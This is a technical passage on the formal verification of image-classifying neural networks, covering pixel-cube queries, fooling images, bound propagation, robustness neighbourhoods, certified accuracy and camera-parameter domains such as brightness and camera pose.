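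AlexNet is an old network, so *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. It also tested a much simpler method, which starts from a black image, gives one randomly chosen colour value a new random level, and keeps the change if the confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 98.02% on ResNet-50, with 1.25% of the pixels changed, and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, with 3.62% changed. The mean on ResNet-50 was lower, at 79.53%, because some classes reached much lower confidence. On ViT-B/16 the method succeeded for all 1,000 classes.

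One remedy is to add the fooling images to the training data as a class of their own. Nguyen and colleagues did this with LeNet for 15 rounds, and each new network was as easy to fool as the last. It helped with AlexNet, where median confidence on new patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining the final layer of ResNet-50 also worked against the older pixel-by-pixel search, whose median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. But the simpler search still reached 99.72% with three times as many attempts. So retraining can block one way of finding fooling images and still leave many of them in the cube.

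The weakness affects encoders as well as classifiers. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn images into lists of numbers that search and filtering systems compare for similarity. They made nearly blank images for 1,000 ImageNet classes by changing, on average, less than 1% of the colour values in a white image. OpenCLIP ranked the intended class first in 94.1% of cases and DINOv3 in 85.8%. For "Irish water spaniel", a white canvas with a few coloured dots scored higher than the real photographs of the breed shown beside it.

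The result on ViT-B/16 is the most damaging for a verifier. Whichever label a postcondition forbids, the network will assign it to some almost black image, so the property would fail even if someone could remove every recognisable picture of that class from the cube. None of these experiments used a driving network, but Cheng and colleagues report that verification from the cube always produced counterexamples that experts rejected.

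### No right answer to compare with

Noise causes a different problem for a requirement such as "the reported distance to the lane centre is within 20 centimetres of the true distance". A patch of noise shows no lane, so there is no true distance, and the reported distance is neither right nor wrong. The engineer could write a postcondition that allows any output for such arrays, or one that requires a special "no lane" output. In both cases the query must specify which arrays show no lane, which is again the unknown set.

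One alternative is to compare the network's outputs with each other instead of with the correct labels. Global robustness, for example, requires that small changes leave the label unchanged at every input, not just around chosen pictures. Taken literally, this is impossible for any classifier that uses more than one label. Suppose a picture of a cat is gradually blended into a picture of a dog. All of the blends lie in the cube, and the label has to change somewhere along the way. At that point, an arbitrarily small change flips it.

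*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) avoids this problem by requiring stable answers only on inputs where the network is confident enough, including meaningless noise. This property is meaningful over the whole cube and needs no ground truth, and a proof of it would also cover the real images. But the nearly black images show that a confidence threshold doesn't exclude noise, so the proof can still fail because of an array that no camera will produce. Even a successful proof would show only that the network's confident answers are stable, not that they are correct.

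### Bounds that are too wide

Even a property that is true over the whole cube can be out of reach, because the verifier's bounds become too wide to prove it. The reason is visible in a single neuron. Before its ReLU, the neuron computes a weighted sum

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If each input xᵢ lies in an interval of width dᵢ, then z lies in an interval of width |w₁|d₁ + … + |wₙ|dₙ. Over the cube, every dᵢ is 1, so the width is the sum of the absolute weights. In a neighbourhood with ε = 2/255, each input can move by 2/255 in either direction, so its interval has width 4/255, about 1/64 of its width over the cube.

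Consider a network with 3,072 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output y. Each hidden neuron has weights of 0.02, half of them positive and half negative, and the output adds the hidden values with weights of 0.1, again half positive and half negative. All the constants b are zero. Interval bound propagation gives these widths:

| Quantity | Pixel cube | Neighbourhood, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 1 | 0.016 |
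| Hidden neuron before ReLU | 61.44 | 0.96 |
| Hidden neuron after ReLU | 30.72 | at most 0.96 |
| Output y | 307.2 | at most 9.64 |

Suppose y must be positive and equals 6 for the reference image. Within the neighbourhood, y can't change by more than 4.82, so it is at least 1.18 and the proof succeeds. Over the cube, the bounds on y are −153.6 and 153.6, so they don't establish that y is positive.

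The first layer's bounds are wide but correct. Setting every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every other pixel to 0 produces z = 30.72. The error arises in the second layer, where the method assumes that all hidden neurons can reach their extremes together. In the worst case, the 100 hidden neurons are 50 pairs of identical copies, and the output adds one copy of each pair and subtracts the other. Then y is 0 for every image, but the method still returns −153.6 to 153.6. Straight-line bounds on each ReLU narrow this range only to −76.8 to 76.8.

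A verifier can recover precision by splitting on the sign of each ReLU's input, but over the cube this also takes a lot of computation. In the example, every hidden neuron's interval runs from −30.72 to 30.72, so all 100 signs are undetermined and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. In the neighbourhood, a neuron's sign is undetermined only if its value for the reference image lies within 0.48 of zero.

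Verifiers can time out even when the intervals are narrow. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen posed 60,000 robustness questions, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255, about six networks trained with the aim of making proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, left 2,994 of the questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14.33% of those about one network.

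### Values between the whole numbers

The cube also contains arrays that no image file can hold, because an 8-bit file stores only 256 levels per value, while the verifier treats each value as a real number. A proof still applies to stored images, since whatever holds for all real values between 0 and 1 also holds for the 256 stored ones. A counterexample, however, may use values that no file can store. For example, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which appeared earlier in the encoding of logic problems, is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If a one-pixel camera stores only black or white, the property "the output is at most zero" is true of every picture it can store, but a verifier working with real numbers correctly returns "SAT" with a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

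Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured how often attacks fail once their results are converted to integer pixel values. They point out that an image classifier rescales the stored integers before passing them to the network, and that most attack programs only look for inputs to the network itself. When they ran 20 such programs and converted the results back to integers, 14 lost some of their successes. For eight, the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, and in the worst cases from 100% to about 10%. These were attack programs rather than verifiers, but a verifier's real-valued counterexamples can fail in the same way.

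The effect of rounding depends on how far a counterexample breaks the postcondition. Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most 1/510. In the network above, this can shift y by at most 1.2, so any counterexample that breaks the postcondition by more than that survives. Carlini and Wagner observed the same pattern in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They found that rounding rarely spoiled attacks that could change pixels by 10%, but they had to account for it in their own attacks, which made much smaller changes. High-confidence answers on nearly black images will therefore probably survive storage. But when ε is below 1/255, the neighbourhood around a stored image contains infinitely many arrays, and the stored image is the only one that a file can hold.

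When rounding destroys a counterexample, another storable image may still be one. Carlini and Wagner restored attacks that rounding had weakened by searching nearby integer images, changing one pixel at a time. *DMS* (2024) uses the network's gradient to choose the direction of rounding so that the attack keeps working. If these repairs fail, it is still unknown whether a storable counterexample exists. An engineer could add the whole-number condition to the query, but the verifier would then have to handle 256 separate cases per value. The condition would also be wrong if the software resizes the image before the network reads it, because averaging neighbouring pixels can produce fractional values.

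Tolerances cause a related confusion. To allow for rounding errors, the organisers of earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small fixed amount, which can change the problem. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1, and the output, which equals x, must not exceed 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input 1.00005 is permitted and violates it. One tool could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both could be correct under the rules. The effect adds up over many inputs. If each of the 3,072 values in the example network may exceed its limit by 0.0001, y can change by 0.06.

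This is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers kept a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, but put counterexamples that depend on it into a separate category. A tool that submits such a counterexample gets full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise another tool that answered "holds". The rules don't require the input to be one that a file could store. An array with every value at 0.5 passes, although 0.5 corresponds to level 127.5.

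### Failures, irrelevant failures and undecided queries

When a proof over the cube fails, the result can mean three different things, though people easily read it as "the network is unsafe". For the car on the oval track, the verifier may have found a picture of a right-hand bend for which the network steers left. That is a true failure, and the engineer should repair the network. The verifier may instead have found speckle or a mirror image of the track, which is also a valid counterexample to the query as written. It reports "SAT" in both cases, so somebody has to look at the picture. The third possibility is that the verifier ran out of time or had bounds too wide to decide. Then there is no picture, and the property may well be true. In the network with 50 pairs of identical neurons, for example, y never exceeds 1, but bounds of −153.6 and 153.6 are too wide to prove it.

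An irrelevant counterexample doesn't show whether the network fails on relevant images. The verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, and a true failure may lie elsewhere in the cube. Excluding the rejected array and running the query again doesn't help much, because the output of these networks changes continuously with the input. If an array breaks the postcondition by some margin, all sufficiently similar arrays break it too, so the verifier can return one that differs by a millionth in a single pixel. The engineer therefore has to exclude whole regions of the cube at once and know that they contain no relevant images.

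## Small neighbourhoods around known images

Local robustness, the property most often verified for image networks, avoids the unknown set by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. If r is that reference image, c its label and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel value, the query is

for every x with |xᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i, f(x) = c.

With ε = 2/255, a value stored as 120 may lie anywhere between 118 and 122, and all the values may change at once, independently of each other. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) still use this domain and describe it as a model of imperceptible noise.

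A network that outputs a number instead of a class needs a different postcondition. In the general form given by Cordeiro and colleagues, the output may differ from the output at r by at most δ. Suppose a lane-keeping network must estimate the distance to the lane centre to within 20 centimetres, and its error is 5 centimetres on a reference picture r for which someone measured the true distance. A proof with δ = 15 centimetres then keeps the error within 20 centimetres throughout the neighbourhood, provided the true distance is the same in every picture there.

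That proviso is an assumption about the world, and the verifier can't check it because the query contains no ground truth. For a classifier, the assumption is that the reference label is correct for every image in the neighbourhood. To draw conclusions about the whole system, one must also assume that the neighbourhoods of the available reference images together represent the images the camera will deliver.

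### Pictures whose label changes

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that a human can't tell apart the pictures in a region around the image, so all of them have the same true class. The user chooses this region, for example by giving its diameter. If the user makes it too wide, the verifier still proves the property as written, and the result doesn't reveal the mistake.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such mistakes in MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on a black background. Researchers had been proving robustness on these digits with ε as large as 0.4. At that size, a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 and the black background can brighten from 0 to 0.4, enough to draw a visible grey stroke.

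Researchers altered test digits in two ways. A program took images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, picked the one closest to the original, and used it to change the original within the limit ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

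| Altered by | ε | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0% |
| program | 0.3 | 21% |
| hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| program | 0.4 | 37% |
| hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They then tested a network for which other researchers had proved that 87% of the test digits keep their label throughout the neighbourhood at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images for that ε, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proofs, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. If those 50 digits had proofs at the usual rate of 87%, then at least 75% of them have both a valid proof of the old label and a human consensus on a new one. The proofs are correct, but the label they certify is wrong for some of the images they cover.

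Training for robustness made the mismatch with people's labels worse. Tramèr and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on the images that people had relabelled. At ε = 0.4, its labels matched people's on 51% of them, compared with 8% for one of the networks trained to resist small changes. That network's outputs barely changed when grey strokes turned one digit into another.

A better distance measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because with it one could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known image. The circularity argument about pedestrians and stop signs therefore also applies to the shape of the neighbourhood.

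An ε of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels out of 255, far more than anyone allows on colour photographs. But labels can also change within the smaller neighbourhoods used for photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, at the common setting of ε = 8/255. They ran a standard attack program against their best network and showed people the images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on them. The human study was small, but the attack was designed to fool a network and changed the true label only by accident, so a deliberate search like the one on digits might find more such neighbourhoods.

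A smaller ε makes such changes rarer, but how small it must be depends on the picture. The pixels of an object and its background can each shift by ε towards the other, so any object whose contrast is at most 2ε can vanish within the neighbourhood. In the earlier example, white paint and asphalt differ by 0.7 in full sun, or about 178 levels, and no reasonable ε is large enough to erase the marking. At dusk, with one sixty-fourth of the light and the same exposure, they differ by fewer than three levels. The neighbourhood at ε = 2/255 then contains a picture of plain asphalt, so a proof that the network reports a lane marking throughout the neighbourhood would also prove that it reports one where there is none.

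### New pictures outside every neighbourhood

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the data manifold, meaning the inputs a network receives in operation, because there is no reason to require any particular output for other inputs. The usual substitute for the manifold is the union of small regions around all the training images.

The convex hull of the three-pixel camera contained every real picture, along with some useless ones. This union of neighbourhoods also contains useless pictures, such as photographs with a fine speckle that no camera would produce, but it can leave out real ones. It is therefore not an over-approximation, and a proof about it doesn't extend to the relevant images.

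In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) examined how much such a union leaves out. They call the approach "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting, because it certifies only neighbourhoods of images the developers already have. They show a test image of a "1" whose closest training image differs from it by 0.5294 in at least one pixel. Another image lies within 0.2 of that training image, and the network misclassifies it as an 8. A neighbourhood wide enough to reach the test image would therefore include the misclassified image, and the proof would fail.

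Geng and colleagues also measured the distances between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. For every digit, the distance between even the closest pair was well over 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. A neighbourhood of that size around a training image therefore contains no other MNIST image of the same digit, and they report that such neighbourhoods cover 0% of test images. They conclude that specifications should refer to the network's internal activity instead of pixels.

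A larger ε does not fix this. At ε = 0.5, every image's neighbourhood contains the same uniform grey image, with all pixels at 0.5, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from it. A network gives that grey image only one label, so the property must fail for every reference image with a different label. The test image at 0.5294 lies beyond that limit, even though it is a "1", the digit whose images resemble one another most.

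These distances are so large because each one is the largest change in any single pixel. Suppose the three-pixel camera's training images are (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). The missing image, (0,1,0), is at distance 1 from both, although the bar has moved by only one pixel. In the earlier example, when the lane marking crossed into the next pixel in full sun, that pixel changed by 0.7, which is about 89 times an ε of 2/255.

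Camera noise alone can put a new photograph of an unchanged scene outside the neighbourhood. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If independent noise with a standard deviation of one level disturbs each value, then after rounding about 1.2% of them, or nearly 1,900, differ by more than two levels from a noise-free reference picture. One such value is enough to put the picture outside the neighbourhood at ε = 2/255, so practically every new photograph of the scene falls outside. At ε = 5/255, more than 99% of the photographs would fall inside. An engineer who knows the camera's noise can choose an ε that covers it, but the values in common use come from benchmarks, not from measurements of a camera.

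Geng and colleagues took their measurements on one collection of small images of digits. Photographs of roads have far more pixels, each of which can exceed the limit, and they vary in more ways than centred digits on a black background. They could in principle still lie closer together than the digits do, if a car passes the same spot often enough in the same light.

### A tiny share of the pixel cube

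People sometimes make the point about coverage with volumes, and the numbers are spectacular. At ε = 2/255, each value's interval is at most 4/255 wide, so for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels the neighbourhood fills at most

(4/255)¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁷¹⁶²⁵

of the pixel cube. A hundred million such neighbourhoods, one for each image in a very large training set, would fill at most about 10⁻²⁷¹⁶¹⁷ of it.

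The relevant images themselves take up almost none of the cube, so these figures don't show whether the neighbourhoods cover them. The three-pixel camera, for example, produces only three pictures, which have no volume. Neighbourhoods with ε = 0.001 around them fill three billionths of the cube but cover everything the camera can produce.

At ε = 2/255, each stored value can take up to five levels, so a single neighbourhood contains up to 5¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ different image files, or about 10¹⁰⁵²¹⁵. A camera running at 30 frames per second for a century would record fewer than 10¹¹ frames. Almost none of the images that the proof covers will ever occur, and these counts don't show how many of the camera's frames it covers.

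Larger neighbourhoods don't necessarily help either. Geng and colleagues note that increasing ε tenfold makes the neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 image 10³⁰⁷² times larger, and that the larger neighbourhood contains garbage as well as good images. To find out whether it also contains photographs of other cats or lorries, one has to measure how far such photographs are from the reference image.

### Uses that survive these objections

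Neighbourhoods became the standard domain because the property is exact and anyone can check whether an image belongs to the domain by subtracting one list of pixel values from another. No other restriction on photographs considered so far allows that.

Failed proofs are also more useful in small neighbourhoods than over the whole pixel cube, where experts rejected the counterexamples. A counterexample at ε = 2/255 usually looks like a photograph that someone has labelled, so an engineer can't easily dismiss it. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) consider small neighbourhoods reasonably well suited to computer vision on similar grounds. They argue that every point in the space of pixel values corresponds to a valid image, while a small region around a sentence's numerical code may contain no other sentence. Over the whole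 cube, the claim about images is true only if "valid" means that a screen could display the array, but close to a photograph it is nearly true in the ordinary sense too.

The best case for neighbourhoods comes from security. For years, researchers answered each new attack on image classifiers with a defence, which a later attack then broke. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this history and explain how certificates differ. A proof over the neighbourhood holds whatever method the attacker uses, as long as the change stays within ε. The neighbourhood is the right input domain when someone tampers with images between the camera and the network and has to keep the changes too small to notice. The coverage objection is then much weaker, because the tampered images are by definition close to the originals.

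The guarantee covers only changes to the image that stay within ε. Cullen and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting the picture will probably exceed that limit. A sticker on a road sign probably will too. Someone who controls the image file has no reason to stay within ε unless people or programs inspect the images.

The proof also doesn't help with a picture that nobody has labelled. If the verifier were fast enough, an engineer could try to solve the coverage problem by running it on each picture as it arrives from the camera. The neighbourhood would then always be in the right place, but the only label available would be the network's own answer. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate gives a distance within which this answer doesn't change, and that it doesn't show the answer to be correct. An image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the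 wrong class. Even a classifier that gives the same answer to every image gets a certificate for all of them. The correct answer is known for a training image, but the camera is very unlikely to deliver that image again.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may even harm security, since an attacker who can read them learns where not to search. This is a stronger reason to keep certificates secret than to avoid computing them. They also make the broader complaint that the word "certified" suggests more safety than the proofs provide. That complaint applies to accidental errors as much as to attacks.

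### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers summarise neighbourhood proofs by certified accuracy, the share of held-out test images for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report some of the highest values so far. They train a "teacher" network on attacked images, then train a second network of the same design to reproduce the teacher's outputs, penalising wide interval bounds to make the second network easier to verify. They verify it with α,β-CROWN, the competition winner.

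| Images | ε | Correct on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% |

These are the best results among the ReLU networks compared. SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron, reaches 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

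The attack result also matters for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Of every 100 images, the network misclassifies 21 with no pixels changed, and a standard set of attacks makes it misclassify another 11. The verifier proves the network robust on 65, and the remaining three have neither a proof nor a successful attack.

The teacher network is more accurate than its student, classifying 88.67% of the unchanged images correctly, and it withstands the same attacks on 72.41% of images, against 68.39% for the student. Yet its certified accuracy is about zero, because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network is fragile or just that it is hard to analyse. Developers who want proofs have to accept some loss of accuracy, which was almost 20 percentage points at ε = 8/255.

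All of these images are small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) adds ImageNet photographs to the comparison, but at a reduced size. *LipNeXt* (2026) is part of another line of work, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change in each pixel value. In its CIFAR-10 comparison, the best network at a radius of 108/255 is an older one called AOL, which certifies 49.0%. A change of that length can alter one pixel value by 108 levels or all 3,072 of them by just under two levels each. This 49.0% and the 35.84% in the table therefore describe different sets of images and can't be used to rank the two networks.

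Certified accuracy on a test set can also be used to estimate robustness on new images. If the test images are a fair sample of what the system will meet, a certified accuracy of 65.08% estimates how often a new image will get its correct label despite any change of up to 2/255. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. Robustness is proved for each certified test image, but extending the result to new images is a statistical inference. That inference is unreliable if the test images are unrepresentative, for example if they were taken on sunny days and the car drives at night.

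Certified accuracy also depends on the assumption that the label stays constant throughout each neighbourhood. This assumption can fail when ε is large, which makes a perfect score undesirable. For digits at ε = 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues could turn 26% of the images they altered by hand into a different digit. If that share holds for the whole test set, a network with a certified accuracy of 94% must have proofs for some digits whose neighbourhoods contain a picture that people read as another digit, and these make up at least 20% of the test set.

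## Sets of images described by brightness, camera position or simulator settings

A pixel neighbourhood lets every value change independently of the others, but real causes of change rarely act that way. When a cloud covers the sun, the whole road darkens at once. When a car drifts sideways, all the lane markings move in the picture together. A few numbers describe such a change even if it alters every pixel value, so an engineer can put the precondition on those numbers and let a known function turn them into images. If s stands for the numbers, R for their permitted range and g for the function, the query becomes

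for every s in R, f(g(s)) is acceptable.

The verifier treats g, the function that maps settings s to an image, as extra layers in front of the network. The input domain is the set of all images g(s). It has at most as many dimensions as s has entries, often one or two.

A two-pixel example shows the gain from describing a set of images by brightness. Let f = x₁ − x₂ and take the reference picture (0.6, 0.4), for which f is 0.2. A common brightness shift b turns the picture into (0.6 + b, 0.4 + b) and leaves f at 0.2. The neighbourhood with ε = 0.1 contains all these pictures for shifts of up to 0.1, but it also contains pictures for which f differs, from 0 at (0.5, 0.5) to 0.4 at (0.7, 0.3). The postcondition f ≥ 0.1 therefore holds for every shifted picture but fails for some pictures in the neighbourhood.

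To benefit from this, the verifier has to keep the brightness parameter b as an input. If it first computes a separate range for each pixel, it loses the constraint that the same b changes both pixels, and the result is again the box containing every combination of values in those ranges.

### Changes to a single picture

The most direct check is to run the network on every image in the domain. Although b can take infinitely many values, image files store whole numbers, so shifts of up to 25 levels produce at most 51 different files. A neighbourhood of the same size around a small colour picture contains up to 51³⁰⁷² images, or about 10⁵²⁴⁶.

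Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis that relies on pixel values being rounded. When a picture is rotated, for example, each new pixel gets its value from a few neighbouring pixels of the original, and a tiny change of angle usually leaves all the rounded values the same. VeriVis finds the angles at which a rounded value changes and tests one angle from each interval between them. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, at most 95,496 angles cover every case. For many common image changes, the number of versions to test grows no faster than the cube of the picture's size.

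VeriVis needs only the network's outputs, so the size of the network hardly matters. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen systems with it, including ImageNet classifiers, driving networks and the commercial image services of Google and Amazon, using twelve kinds of image change. On average, 31.7% of the test images passed. A completed enumeration decides every case, so most of the other images presumably had at least one altered version that broke the requirement. A driving network passes if its steering angle stays within a fixed distance of the angle it gave for the original image, even if that angle was wrong.

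Enumeration becomes expensive when changes are combined. The 95,496 rotations with 51 brightness shifts each already make 4.9 million runs for one picture.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, write changes to an image as constraints that a solver can handle together with the network. For brightness and contrast, each pixel value x becomes μx + ν. Because the image is fixed, x is a constant and the expression is linear in the unknowns μ and ν. For shifts by whole pixels, they introduce one binary variable for each permitted shift and require exactly one of them to be 1. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel would need too many such variables, so they add a layer that lets every pixel value move by a further amount ρ, which over-approximates the true set if ρ is large enough.

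A pixel neighbourhood is a poor way to describe changes such as brightening. In one example, a brightened digit that anyone can still read lies at distance 17.16 from the original, while a digit covered in noise lies at 16.02. Any neighbourhood of the original wide enough to include the brightened digit also includes the noisy one, whose label is much less clear.

Their measurements are harder to accept than their encoding. They tested a small digit network, which has 93% accuracy, on 100 digits that it classified correctly. With ν between 0.01 and 0.03 and μ between 0.99 and 1.01, only two digits kept their label, which is surprisingly few for such a small change. The results for shrinking a digit contradict each other. Seven digits passed for all factors from 2 to 9, so at least those seven should also pass for factors from 2 to 7, but none passed for that range and only five were undecided.

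The zooming test, as defined, enlarges the upper left corner of the picture. At factor 11 the network receives only nine corner pixels, which are black in nearly every digit of this collection, so its input is almost the same black square whatever the digit was. Only digits with the label that the network gives this square can pass. A range on a meaningful parameter still relies on the original label staying correct throughout the range, which it did not do here.

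### The runway-object study

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) assessed how brightness and contrast changes affect a prototype network from Airbus, which had collected video from 400 flights. The network classifies images from a taxiing aircraft's camera as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It takes 32 × 32 greyscale images, has roughly 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

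To encode brightness, they added one input b and connected it to every pixel with weight 1, so the next layer receives xᵢ + b. An ordinary verifier (here, Marabou) can then treat b like any other input. To encode contrast, they chose a middle grey m = 0.2585 and scaled each pixel's difference from it by a factor c, which gives m + c(xᵢ − m). They also posed ordinary neighbourhood queries, which they call noise, and queries that combine noise with brightness.

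A proof for shifts of up to 0.3 also covers shifts of up to 0.1, and a counterexample at 0.1 also counts at 0.3, because the larger range contains the smaller one. Elboher and colleagues used this to deduce about 60% of the answers without running the verifier. They still allowed more than six hours per query.

| Change | Size | Images | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
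| Brightness | up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | up to 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | up to 90% | 1,145 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise | up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The smaller total leaves out 48 images whose analysis exceeded 80 hours.

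Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and they find this reassuring because outdoor light is hard to predict. But any network must be at least as robust to a common brightness shift of up to 0.1 as to noise with ε = 0.1, because the noise neighbourhood contains all the shifted images. The study does show how large the gap is, with 1,073 proofs for brightness and 14 for noise. The noise was also strong, since a change of 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness levels, more than the 8 common in tests on colour photographs.

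The proofs for brightness also don't cover every change in lighting. With half the light, the earlier values for sunlit paint and asphalt, 0.8 and 0.1, become 0.4 and 0.05. A common shift lowers both values by the same amount, so it can't produce this pair. Halving the contrast around 0.2585 gives 0.53 and 0.18 instead. Neither domain therefore contains the picture taken in half the light, however wide the brightness range. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's version does contain it, with μ = 0.5 and ν = 0, because it scales and shifts at once.

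g also leaves out overexposure. A shift of 0.5 raises paint at 0.8 to 1.3, but a real sensor's reading stops at 1. An engineer could add this cut-off to g by writing the smaller of z and 1 as 1 − ReLU(1 − z), but the verifier would then have to handle one more ReLU per pixel.

### From a picture to a scene

Operations on a photograph can't reproduce the effect of moving the camera. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres to the side, a post 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels in the picture and a sign 20 metres away shifts by 5. Shifting the whole photograph can't produce both movements, and it can't reveal the parts of the scene that the post was hiding. To compute the new picture, g needs a three-dimensional model of the scene.

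With such a model, Girard-Satabin and colleagues fill both blanks in their pedestrian query. They write S for the set of a simulator's settings, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians, and state the property as

∀s ∈ S, Φ(s, f(g(s))).

The domain is now a range of settings s. Because Φ refers to s, it can be used to compare the network's output with the pedestrians' actual positions in the simulated scene.

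Girard-Satabin and colleagues also divide the driving software into a perception part p, which should recover the settings s from the picture g(s), and a reasoning part r, which decides what to do. They require p(g(s)) to differ from s by at most some tolerance for every s, though p may ignore irrelevant settings such as decoration. The reasoning part then works on a few meaningful numbers, so verifying it is similar to verifying ACAS Xu. If traffic rules differ between countries, only r needs a new proof. End-to-end networks, which go straight from picture to steering, don't have this division, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that introducing it may reduce performance.

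Their demonstration is very small. The "simulator" is a short program that places white one-pixel obstacles on a black picture, and the network must raise an alert if one lies in the lower half. They report a proof that the trained network never misses an obstacle there. The proof did not need to involve a simulator, because they could describe the set of possible pictures directly by requiring each pixel to be 0 or 1. The 19,650 pictures counted earlier are also few enough to test individually. They left the hard part, turning a realistic simulator into formulas, to later work.

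### Tiling the positions of a camera

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) includes a camera model in its proof. The scene is a straight road with a centreline and two side lines, viewed by a camera at a fixed height. The state has two variables, the camera's sideways offset δ from the centreline (−40 to 40 units) and its viewing angle θ (−60 to 60 degrees). One unit is about 5 centimetres, so the camera can be up to about 2 metres to either side. The network estimates both variables from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.

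Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into small rectangles, called tiles. They used tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which makes 960,000.
2. Read off the range of the ground truth in each tile. For a tile with offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, the true offset lies in that range.
3. For each pixel, compute the range of values it can take while the camera moves within the tile. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every picture from the tile.
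4. Use a verifier to bound the network's output over the box.
5. Compare the two ranges. If the output lies between 9.6 and 10.9 in this tile, the error is at most the larger of 10.9 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.6, which is 0.9 units.

The third step replaces the missing pixel formula, and it works because the scene is simple. A straight ray runs from each pixel through the camera to a point on the road or in the sky. As the camera moves within a tile, the point moves over a small patch of road. The program needs only the leftmost and rightmost points of that patch, because brightness varies only across the road.

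Where a side line meets the road, the brightness rises from 0.3 to 1.0 over two units. Moving the camera sideways by a tile's width changes a pixel there by up to 0.035, or 9 levels. Turning the camera shifts distant points more than near ones. The row of pixels just below the sky shows the road about 250 units ahead, where a turn of 0.1 degrees moves the point by 0.44 units and can change the pixel by 39 levels. Both changes are larger than the usual ε of 2/255. The proof can still succeed because most pixels show plain road or sky and hardly change.

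The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. For every picture this camera can take of this road, the offset error is at most 12.66 units, or 63 centimetres, and the angle error is at most 7.13 degrees. Yang and Rinard also tested sample positions and found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees. The true worst offset error is therefore between 46 and 63 centimetres, so most of the offset bound comes from the network's actual error rather than from looseness in the bound.

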